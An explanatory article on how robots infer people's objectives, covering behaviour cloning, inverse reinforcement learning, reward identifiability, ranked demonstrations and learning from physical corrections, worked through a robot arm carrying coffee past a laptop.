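# How robots infer what people want: demonstrations, play, foundation models and the problem of representing objectives

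## What does it mean to infer a person's objective?

Reward learning is the area of robotics and machine learning that studies how a robot can infer a person's objective, meaning what the person wants from its behaviour, when nobody has written it down in full. The evidence can be a demonstration, a push on the robot's arm, a choice between two recorded motions, an instruction, or the state in which people leave a room. The robot estimates the objective from this evidence and uses the estimate to plan its motions.

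Suppose someone asks a robot arm on a table to "bring me the coffee". The arm has to carry a full mug across the table, past an open laptop, to where the person sits. The request mentions only the coffee, but the person also wants the arm to keep the mug upright and not move it over the keyboard. They would rather not have hot liquid swing past their face, and they don't want to wait two minutes. Most people wouldn't think to say any of this until the arm got it wrong.

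*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar scene, in which a robot arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm may tilt the mug so far that coffee will spill, which anyone would consider a mistake, or carry it higher above the table than this person likes, which is a matter of taste. The robot needs to learn about both, and tastes differ between people and can change from day to day.

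### States, trajectories and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, including, for example, the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and where the mug, the laptop and the person are. An action is what the robot does next, such as the torques it applies at its joints. A trajectory, usually written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state.

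A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or trajectory, with higher numbers for better ones. It is the usual formal representation of a person's objective, but the person has that objective whether or not any formula captures it.

Many methods build the reward out of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the person, such as distance from the laptop, and the weights are numbers for how much each feature counts. With φ(ξ) for the list of feature values that a trajectory adds up to, and w for the weights, the reward is

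R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

As an invented example, suppose a person cares only about path length (in metres) and closeness to the laptop (from 0 to 1). The direct path is 1.0 m long with a closeness of 0.8, and a detour is 1.4 m long with a closeness of 0.1. If the person's weights are −1 on length and −2 on closeness, the direct path scores −2.6 and the detour −1.6, so the detour is better. For another person, whose weight on closeness is only −0.5, the direct path is slightly better, at −1.4 against −1.45.

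If the robot has the right features, it only needs to infer their weights. This is a strong assumption, because the robot cannot put a weight on something it has no feature for. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) notes that hand-coded features keep the inference manageable but may be too simple for complex tasks, while neural networks can express more but may need much more human data.

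### What a robot could take away from watching

A robot that watches someone carry a mug could copy the person's actions. The standard method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to match the person's action in every recorded state. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* gives a version that minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the person's, summed over the recordings. The policy has little to guide it in states that the recordings don't contain, and a small error can take the robot into one. If a laptop was on the left in every demonstration but is now on the right, a robot that copies may carry the mug straight over it.

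The robot could instead infer the person's goal position. In shared autonomy, where a person steers and the robot helps, the robot often infers this goal from the person's inputs and helps reach it. Losey and colleagues point out that earlier systems of this kind treat the goal as the only unknown part of the objective. In the coffee example, the goal determines where the mug ends up but not the route it takes, including whether it passes over the keyboard.

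Inferring why a person acts means inferring the reward function, which is useful because it also applies in new situations. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm down, closer to the table. A robot that only adjusts its path has learned only about that path, while one that revises its reward function will also move closer to a second table further along, as Losey and colleagues note. A different arm couldn't replay the first one's torques, but it could plan its own motion from the same reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same argument and adds that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the second agent's situation differs mildly from the first's.

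A learned reward often fails to carry over to new environments, though it should, according to Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Demonstrations from one place mix up what the person wants with what that place allowed, and even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If the laptop was always out of the arm's reach, demonstrations at that table would never reveal how much the person cares about it. They propose teaching in several environments, chosen so that each reveals something the others don't.

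### Why people don't just write the reward down

People can usually list what matters to them, but it is much harder to say how much of one thing they would give up for another. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example of a task where it may be difficult to specify these trade-offs exactly. A rule that looks sensible can also reward the wrong behavior. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

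*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that must balance efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. Raising the weight on efficiency to smooth the arm's motion in one room may make it pass too close to someone in another. In the paper's case study, a designer chooses weights that produce the right motion in two training environments. Many of the 1,371 candidate weightings checked would have done equally well there, but they produce very different motions in two test environments. A hand-written reward can therefore work in every environment the designer tries and still be wrong. After one improved trajectory and one comparison are added, all the remaining candidates give the correct motion in all four environments. This is a constructed example with the true weights known in advance, so it doesn't show how well real people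 would teach the robot.

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and immediately faced the difficulty that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Over the next two decades, researchers also began to infer rewards from comparisons, corrections, instructions and other evidence.

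### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed a common formalism for all these signals, called reward-rational choice. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options. To interpret that choice, it needs the set C of everything the person could have done and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a shove or a button press.

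The formalism then assumes noisily rational choice: the person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When each option c corresponds to one trajectory ψ(c), the probability of choosing c is

P(c | R, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. In the example above the detour was better by 1, so someone with those weights would pick it over the direct path 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. (Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use the same letter for a temperature, which runs the other way.)

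The robot inverts this with Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice. Suppose it considers the two laptop weights, −2 and −0.5, equally likely and then sees the person take the detour. How much its belief changes depends on β. At β = 1, its belief in the −2 weight rises from 50% to 60%, and at β = 5 it rises to 69%. At β = 0, its belief stays at 50% because a random choice carries no information. With β at infinity, it rules out the −0.5 weight because a perfect chooser with that weight would have taken the direct path.

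Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. If a person falls short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the exponential form is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way, and sometimes their errors follow a different pattern.

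### What the person is choosing from

In a comparison, the options are explicit. The robot shows two trajectories, perhaps one past the laptop and one around it, and the person picks one. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is still in use. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents it as a way to get a detailed reward signal without designing one from camera images.

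For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, though nobody lists them. One demonstration can carry a lot of information because the robot assumes the person chose something close to the best from this enormous set. The size of the set also makes the sum in the formula hard to compute. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) argues that the set may be infinite, and that the calculation becomes impractical for large sets and non-linear rewards. In its method, the robot compares demonstrations with trajectories it has recorded.

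When a person corrects the arm by pushing it, the options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment. To ground each push in a trajectory, Jeon and colleagues smoothly bend the planned trajectory so that it passes through the point to which the person moved the arm, keeping its start and end fixed. A push away from the laptop thus counts as a preference for the resulting path over all those that other pushes would have produced.

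A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch corresponds to the trajectory so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the allotted time. If someone presses it as the mug approaches the keyboard, the robot should infer that stopping with the mug in mid-air and the coffee undelivered is probably better than completing the trajectory.

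An instruction can also be treated as a choice, and the instructions a person didn't give help a robot interpret the one they did. A robot told "don't go over the laptop" could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted that would have said "stay there", so a robot that considers the alternative instructions can infer that the person doesn't want it to stay still. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If a carpet is unworn but the path beside it is worn, this suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet.

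Once every signal is treated as a choice, combining signals is easy in theory. If the signals are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of signal to give. For example, someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to give the robot a gentle push instead.

The formalism's main weakness is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person was choosing from. If a person guiding the arm by hand can't reach far enough to move it around the laptop, a robot that assumes they could have will conclude that they don't care whether the arm avoids the laptop. Brown and colleagues note that the formalism also cannot encode a full ranking or several equally good picks. They extend it by breaking a ranking into a series of choices, in which each item is chosen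 over everything ranked below it.

### What each source offers and costs

Which kind of feedback reveals most about a person's objective depends on how much feedback the robot gets. In a simulated task, Larian and colleagues measured how far demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and off-switch presses each narrow the possible weights. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, because each one rules out many alternatives at once, while a comparison, correction or off-switch press imposes a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two trajectories. Off-switch presses narrowed them least in both cases. The analysis assumes that every answer is free of error, so it overstates how much all four kinds reveal.

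There is less evidence on how much effort teaching takes from the person. Jeon and colleagues say that kinds of feedback differ in the resources they require, such as human time, but give no figures. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes demonstrations as labour-intensive and explicit feedback, such as button presses, as hard to use in real time.

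Two other sources fit the choice formula less well. Play data are recordings of a person freely handling objects, with no assigned task or labels, so the person's choices don't serve a single objective. Foundation models are large models pretrained on broad data, here mostly language models and vision-language models. Their judgments about what a robot should do aren't choices made by the person whose objective is being inferred.

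| Source | What the person does | What the data can show | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides or steers the arm through the whole task | How features trade off along a good path | Much effort per example, and some skill |
| Correction | Pushes the arm off its course during the task | How the current path should change | A brief effort, but the person must be watching |
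| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | Which is better; with many answers, an ordering of good and bad paths | Little per answer, but many answers |
| Off-switch press | Stops the robot | That standing still beats what was coming | One press, constant attention, and no coffee |
| Language | Says what to do or avoid | Whatever the person thinks to mention | A sentence or two |
| Traces in the world | Nothing beyond ordinary life | What people took trouble to arrange or leave alone | Nothing extra |
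| Play data | Handles objects freely while a system records | What the objects allow, and what people tend to do with them | Time, but no task to prepare or label |
| Foundation model's judgment | Little or nothing; perhaps a short instruction | What people commonly want, which may not be what this person wants | Very little |

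## What do demonstrations reveal?

When a person guides a robot's arm across a table, the robot records a complete trajectory that the person thought good enough to show. The robot can copy the movement or look for an objective that would explain it.

### Copying, and how it drifts

A policy trained by behaviour cloning copies a person's recorded actions, so it has little to guide it once a small error takes the robot outside the recorded states. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and may take the robot even further from those states. In most supervised learning, by contrast, a mistake on one example does not affect the next.

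These errors add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cloned policy has a 1% chance of leaving the recorded states at each step and never returns to them. On average, it is outside the recorded states for 37 steps of a 100-step run and 114 steps of a 200-step run. If each mistake lasted only one step, the averages would be 1 and 2. Real policies recover from some errors, so this model is pessimistic, but it shows how a policy that matches the recordings almost perfectly can fail at a long task.

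More recordings help, especially ones of someone moving the arm out of a bad position. But a policy trained this way still doesn't explicitly represent why the person went around the laptop.

### Four paths across the table

To see how much inverse reinforcement learning can recover, suppose the arm has only four paths to choose from. Two features matter. The first is 1 if the path keeps the mug away from the laptop and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the path keeps the mug away from the person and 0 if it doesn't. The robot considers three hypotheses about the person's weights: they care only about the laptop, only about their own space, or equally about both.

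| Path | Away from laptop | Away from person | Reward if laptop only, weights (2, 0) | Reward if person only, weights (0, 2) | Reward if both, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The person demonstrates B. B is the best path, or tied for best, under every hypothesis, so the robot can infer which path to take at this table but not which hypothesis is correct.

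### Matching the person's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way to do without the why. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and define a policy's feature expectations as the feature totals it produces on average, with later steps discounted:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

where φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). If the robot's feature expectations differ from the person's by at most ε, its value differs by at most ε too, for any weights of length 1 or less. The robot doesn't need to know which weights are the right ones.

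The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it plans the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies and repeats. In the coffee example, it might start with path A. The weights that most favour the demonstration over A are equal on both features, and the best path for those weights is B. B matches the demonstration exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has learned to take B without determining which of the three hypotheses is true.

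On larger problems, the algorithm returns a list of policies. The designer can test them and pick one, or the robot can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the person's. Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough to estimate those averages. With two features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a tolerated loss of 1 on a total reward of at most 10, their formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer are often enough. If the true reward includes something that the features leave out, the possible loss grows with the size of the omission, so a robot with no feature for the laptop could lose a lot of reward.

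Different policies can have the same feature averages. Suppose the demonstrator carries coffee over a keyboard in half the demonstrations and past a person's face in the other half, so that each feature averages 0.5. A robot that does both on every second run and neither on the others matches those averages perfectly. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the two patterns are equally good. Most people would probably disagree, which would mean the weighted sum was wrong.

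### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this ambiguity by choosing the highest-entropy distribution over paths among those that match the demonstrated features. This distribution adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require. For the person who alternates between C and D, it gives each of the four paths a probability of 25%. A is still included because two separate features cannot represent a preference for at least one of them.

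When each action has a predictable result, the maximum-entropy distribution has the form

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ′)) over all paths ξ′. This is the noisily rational choice formula, applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. The robot fits the weights by maximising L(w), the average log-probability of the demonstrations. Its gradient is

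∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(ξ | w) φ(ξ),

where φ̃ is the average of the demonstrated features, and the sum runs over all paths. In words, it is the demonstrated features minus the features the robot expects under its current weights. If the person keeps away from the laptop more often than the current weights predict, the laptop weight goes up. Learning stops when the two averages match.

Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations: six of B, two of C and one each of A and D. Eight of the ten keep away from the laptop and seven from the person, so φ̃ = (0.8, 0.7). With both weights at zero, the model's expected feature values are (0.5, 0.5), so the gradient is (0.3, 0.2). Both weights rise, the laptop's faster, and they settle at about 1.39 and 0.85. The fitted model then gives B a probability of 56%, C 24%, D 14% and A 6%.

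If all ten demonstrations had been B, the gradient would never reach zero, and the weights would grow without limit. A perfectly consistent teacher therefore gives no information about how the two features trade off. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, and the optimisation method of Ziebart and colleagues has a similar effect.

A real task has far too many paths to list, since their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. The algorithm instead works backwards from the possible end states to compute how likely each action is, then forwards from the start to compute how often the robot is expected to visit each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the expected features. When actions have uncertain results, this calculation is an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour.

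Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the other 7,403, given where each began and ended. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The best rival IRL model reached 77.7%. Picking the fastest route by road speed reached 72.4%, so inferring a reward added only about six points. The comparison tests how well the learned reward predicts routes, so it is weaker evidence that the reward describes what the drivers wanted. The model also fits one set of weights to all 25 drivers.

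### Keeping every reward that fits

A robot need not settle on one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior probability for each possible reward function and update it with the demonstrations. They apply the exponential formula to each action separately, scoring it by the total reward the person could expect after taking it and acting optimally from then on. (Their confidence parameter α plays the role of β.)

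In the coffee example, the robot can treat each whole path as one choice. With β = 1, someone who cares only about the laptop, or only about their own space, would choose B with probability e² / (2e² + 2), or 0.44. Someone who cares about both would choose it with probability e² / (e² + 2e + 1), or 0.53. With equal priors, one demonstration of B therefore changes the robot's beliefs to 0.31 for laptop only, 0.31 for space only and 0.38 for both.

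Ten demonstrations of B change the probabilities of the three hypotheses to 0.11, 0.11 and 0.78. The first two stay equally likely however often the person repeats B, because both give B the same probability. A comparison between C and D would distinguish them, as the next section explains. The third hypothesis gains because a person who cared only about the laptop should have chosen C about as often as B. But this person may care only about the laptop and see no reason to show another path once one works, in which case the robot would grow steadily more confident of the wrong answer.

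With many states, there are too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them by a random walk. At each step, the algorithm makes a small change to the current reward function and keeps it with a probability that depends on how well the new version explains the data. To save computation, it stores the current best policy and revises it only when a changed reward makes another action better. The prior can encode general knowledge about the task, such as that most states don't matter much or that a few goal states matter a lot. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. The rewards in these tests were random numbers, and the demonstrators were programs.

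A learner that scores actions separately could mistake the layout of the roads for a preference. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, where the first junction leads either directly to one route or to a fork between the other two. A model that scores actions gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, although the person has no reason to prefer the first, whereas a model that scores whole paths gives each route a third.

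### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

So far the robot has had only three hypotheses. If it considers every possible reward function, some will fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of how the person chooses, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

The simplest case is a reward that is the same everywhere. It makes every path optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration by a perfect chooser. The noisily rational model can rule it out, because a person with no preferences would take each of the four paths a quarter of the time. Ten demonstrations of B in a row are about 2,000 times less likely under that hypothesis than under equal concern for both features. Adding a constant to a reward that does vary is harder to detect. In a task with no end, an extra point at every step changes no choice at all. (In a task that ends on delivery,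 it would encourage the robot to dawdle.)

Rescaling the reward also leaves the ranking of paths unchanged, so a perfect chooser with weights (2, 2) behaves exactly like one with weights (1, 1). A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes if the weights are doubled, but doubling β has the same effect, because the formula contains only the product of β and the weights. The robot can therefore learn the scale of the reward only if it already knows how reliable the person is.

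The least obvious change is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each state's Φ is added when a trajectory reaches that state and subtracted when it leaves, and with the discount included these cancel. The remainder depends only on the starting state, so all trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount. For example, ignoring the discount, a person might award 5 points when the mug crosses the middle of the table and deduct 5 when it arrives. The total for a delivered coffee is unchanged, and a robot that carried the mug back and forth across the middle would lose 5 points each time it went back, so a person whose reward included these extra points would behave exactly as they would without them.

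*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to other models of the person. If the robot sees a perfect chooser's complete policy, including every action that ties for best, it can learn which actions are best in each state and nothing more about the reward. A noisily rational person reveals more, because the probabilities of inferior actions show how much worse they are. If the robot knows β, the only changes to the reward that it cannot detect are potential shaping and one other kind, which involves actions with uncertain results.

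In practice a robot sees trajectories rather than complete policies, and a perfect chooser's trajectories never pass through most states. Many different rewards for those states would fit the demonstrations, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the demonstrated route. IRL therefore has a problem similar to the one that makes cloned policies drift. If someone bumps the arm into a position that an expert would never have reached, the learned reward may be a poor guide to what to do next.

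Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much remains unknown. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The person's policy consists of 400 probabilities, but the four in each state must add up to 1, so it supplies only 300 independent facts and leaves 100 numbers free. More precisely, if v is any function that gives each state a value, then the observed policy π is the right one for the reward

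f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where λ measures how random the person's choices are (it corresponds to 1/β), and the last term averages over the states that may follow. The robot can see that a person likes an action. It cannot tell whether they like the action itself or the situation it leads to.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the robot only has to act well at the table where it learned, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that, for most kinds of data, the rewards that remain possible all make the same trajectories optimal, as long as the environment stays the same. A result from Ramachandran and Amir implies that the robot in the coffee example should plan for the average of the possible rewards, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. After one demonstration of B, the average weights are (1, 1), so the robot takes B, which is right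 under all three hypotheses.

Now suppose a lamp blocks path B. With weights of (1, 1), paths C and D have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. But if the person cares only about the laptop, C has a reward of 2 and D has a reward of 0.

A change in the effects of the robot's actions can do more damage. Suppose that carrying a certain mug quickly spills coffee half the time, and that the person values a quick delivery at 2 if nothing spills and at −10 if something does. The average is −4, and a slow delivery is worth 0, so the person carries the mug slowly. A second reward function that assigns 2 to a spill and −10 to a clean quick delivery has the same average and leads to the same behaviour. Now suppose the mug is replaced with a shallower one that spills nine times out of ten when carried quickly. A quick delivery is then worth −8.8 under the true reward but 0.8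 under the second one, so a robot using the second one carries the mug quickly and usually spills the coffee.

This is the ambiguity about uncertain results that remains even when the person is noisily rational. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever values one picks for the actions whose effects differ between the two environments, some reward function gives those actions those values in the second environment and still fits all the data from the first. The result depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after an action. A robot with a single "spilled" feature, and one weight for it, couldn't assign such arbitrary values to individual actions, but that protection comes from the choice of features, not from the demonstrations.

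A learned reward can fail in a new environment even when it depends only on the state and the action. The last term in Cao and colleagues' formula averages over the next states in the original environment. If actions have different effects in the new environment, that term no longer cancels against the value of the state that actually follows, and the learned reward may lead a robot to do something the person would never do.

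Cao and colleagues show that a robot can recover a person's reward, up to an added constant, if it sees the person act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. Each environment supplies its own equations linking the reward to the value of future states, and normally only one reward satisfies both sets. A single environment can be enough if the task has a fixed length, the reward function doesn't change over time and the robot knows what the final state is worth. The way the person's choices change as the end approaches can then supply the missing equations, provided that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits to states.

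In the coffee example, a second table where the lamp blocks B would help. Suppose the person demonstrates B at the first table and C at the second. Someone who cares only about the laptop would choose C from the remaining three paths with probability 0.79, someone who cares only about their own space with probability 0.11, and someone who cares about both with probability 0.42. The robot's belief that the person cares only about the laptop rises from 0.31 to 0.56, its belief that they care only about their own space falls from 0.31 to 0.08, and its belief that they care about both falls from 0.38 to 0.36. Repeating the demonstration of B at the first table would not have separated the first two possibilities, however many times the person did it.

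All this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the person, including how random their choices are. Two environments that barely differ give nearly the same equations, so small errors in a policy estimated from limited data can lead to large errors in the reward. People are also rarely optimal or noisily rational in exactly the assumed way, which a later section discusses.

### Learning from poor demonstrations

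All the methods so far treat a demonstration as close to the best the person could do. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that may all be poor, provided someone has ranked them. It uses the two-option version of the choice formula to train a neural network to give the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair a larger total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour that maximises the learned reward. On Atari games and simulated movement tasks, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

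The coffee example shows how a robot can do better than its demonstrator. Suppose a clumsy demonstrator manages only paths A, C and D, and someone ranks both C and D above A. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, these rankings mean that both weights must be positive, so B is the best path even though nobody has demonstrated it. This conclusion assumes that the reward has the same form outside the demonstrations as within them. The tasks on which T-REX did well have a built-in score to check the results against, but there is no such score for carrying coffee past someone.

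Later methods often replaced the human ranking with the order of events. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards learned on the assumption that later moments in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. These rewards save labelling and let a robot measure its progress long before the task is over, but they reveal much less about the person's other wishes. For example, a model trained only on time order would count moving a mug closer to its destination as progress, even if the robot was carrying it over a keyboard.

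### What a generalist policy takes from demonstrations

By 2026, some of the most capable robots had returned to copying, on a much larger scale. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, makes espresso and follows spoken-style instructions in unfamiliar kitchens. The model has about five billion parameters and builds on a pretrained vision-language model. It is trained to maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions, given a prompt and what the robot has recently seen, which is behaviour cloning with a detailed label attached to each recording. It has no reward function for comparing, for example, two ways of carrying a mug.

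The prompt can include the task in words ("clean the kitchen"), the next step ("open the fridge door"), and images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate model generates. It can also give a target speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label saying whether the robot makes a mistake. People assigned the quality scores and mistake labels in the training data. When running the robot, the developers always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the range recorded for that task.

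These labels let the developers train on material that would make an ordinary cloned policy worse, including failed attempts and runs by earlier models. In one laundry-folding experiment, they used four sets of recordings, ranging from the best 30% to all of them, and trained one model with labels and one without on each set. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without could get worse. Ai and colleagues also credit the imperfect runs with making the model more robust, because they cover more of the situations a robot can get into. That wider coverage directly addresses the drift problem.

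Results from the π0.7 model weaken one argument for inferring rewards, which is that a robot with a different arm can use those rewards to plan its own movements. π0.7 folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which nobody had collected any laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also used a different grasp, better suited to the larger arms. So a policy can transfer a skill to a new body without an explicit reward function, at least when its training data are broad enough.

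People mostly agree on what a folded shirt should look like, but many of their other wishes vary more. The score of 5 is the annotators' rating of a run, and the user may have different standards. If someone asks π0.7 for coffee without mentioning the laptop, how far the robot keeps the mug from the keyboard depends on the habits of the people who made the recordings. The user can add an instruction about the laptop if they think of it. A later section covers the separate problem of detecting what a person's teaching has left out.

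Those habits can persist even when a robot is explicitly told to do something else. In the training data for clearing tables, dishes always go into one bin and rubbish into another. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, and also to move food from the microwave to the fridge when the recordings only showed the opposite. Their earlier models struggled with both tasks, since a model trained on such data tends to repeat the usual behaviour whatever the instruction. π0.7 did much better, but for the microwave task it needed the generated images as well as the instruction. Other researchers use language to mask out irrelevant parts of a scene, so that a robot is less likely to learn such accidental patterns.

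## What do corrections and comparisons add?

If a person dislikes how a robot carries the coffee, they can push its arm as it moves or say which of two motions they prefer. Either usually takes less effort than demonstrating the whole task again. The robot can also infer what people are careful about from the state of the room, before anyone teaches it anything.

### How a push becomes evidence

Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common scheme, the arm gives way while someone pushes and returns to its planned path when they let go, a little like a spring. If the arm is carrying a mug and its path crosses a laptop, the person has to keep pushing until the mug is past the laptop. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people push a robot because its objective is wrong, so the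 robot should revise the objective as well as the path.

When someone pushes the robot, it bends its planned trajectory ξᵣ to fit the push, as described earlier, and treats the result, ξₕ, as the trajectory the person wanted. It then moves the weights along the difference in features,

w_new = w + α [φ(ξₕ) − φ(ξᵣ)],

where the positive number α sets the size of the step. Finally, it plans the best trajectory for the new weights and follows that one. All this happens while the arm is moving, so the person can see the effect during the same delivery.

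In the example from the opening section, a robot with weights of −1 on path length and −0.5 on closeness to the laptop slightly preferred the direct path (1.0 m, closeness 0.8) to the detour (1.4 m, closeness 0.1). Suppose a push bends the direct path so that it is 1.3 m long with a closeness of 0.3. Length and closeness change by +0.3 and −0.5, so with α = 0.5 their weights become −0.85 and −0.75. The detour now scores −1.27 and the direct path −1.45, so the robot takes the detour without another push.

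The push also made the robot give less weight to keeping the path short, although the person may dislike long paths as much as before and have lengthened this one only because the correction required it. This happens because the rule changes the weight of every feature the push affected. Bajcsy and colleagues note that with many features, the robot would have to work out which one the person meant to correct, probably by gathering more information. If no known feature explains the push, the robot has a different problem, which a later section covers.

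The rule comes from the noisily rational model, with some shortcuts. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people are more likely to push towards trajectories with a high reward, but that they also dislike effort:

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, w) ∝ exp(w · φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²),

where λ sets how much a large change to the path puts people off. Adding up the probabilities of all possible trajectories would take too long while the arm is moving, so they approximate the sum near the current plan. The effort term then drops out, because it doesn't depend on the weights, and what remains is the difference in features. The robot keeps only its single best estimate of the weights, so it has no measure of how sure it is.

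Ten people tried the method on a real arm that began each task with a mistake: it tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning reduced the force they used and the time they spent pushing, and brought the arm's motion closer to the right one. Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't find the robot any more predictable.

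The test was fairly easy for the robot. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objective and showed participants the correct path beforehand. In each task, the robot had only two features to consider, speed and the one it was getting wrong, so there was little doubt about what a push meant. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

### When one push isn't enough

Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may accidentally tilt the mug it is carrying and then have to push again to straighten the mug. A robot that treats each push as separate evidence would infer from the first push that the person doesn't mind a tilted mug.

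Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag between them. A person can push only one arm at a time, so steering the bag towards the right spot squeezes or stretches it until they move the other arm as well. Li and colleagues compared three ways of interpreting the pushes:

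- The *independent* method treats every push as a separate piece of evidence, as Bajcsy and colleagues do.
- The *final* method waits until the person has finished and compares the resulting trajectory with the original plan.
- The *sequence* method scores the whole series of pushes together.

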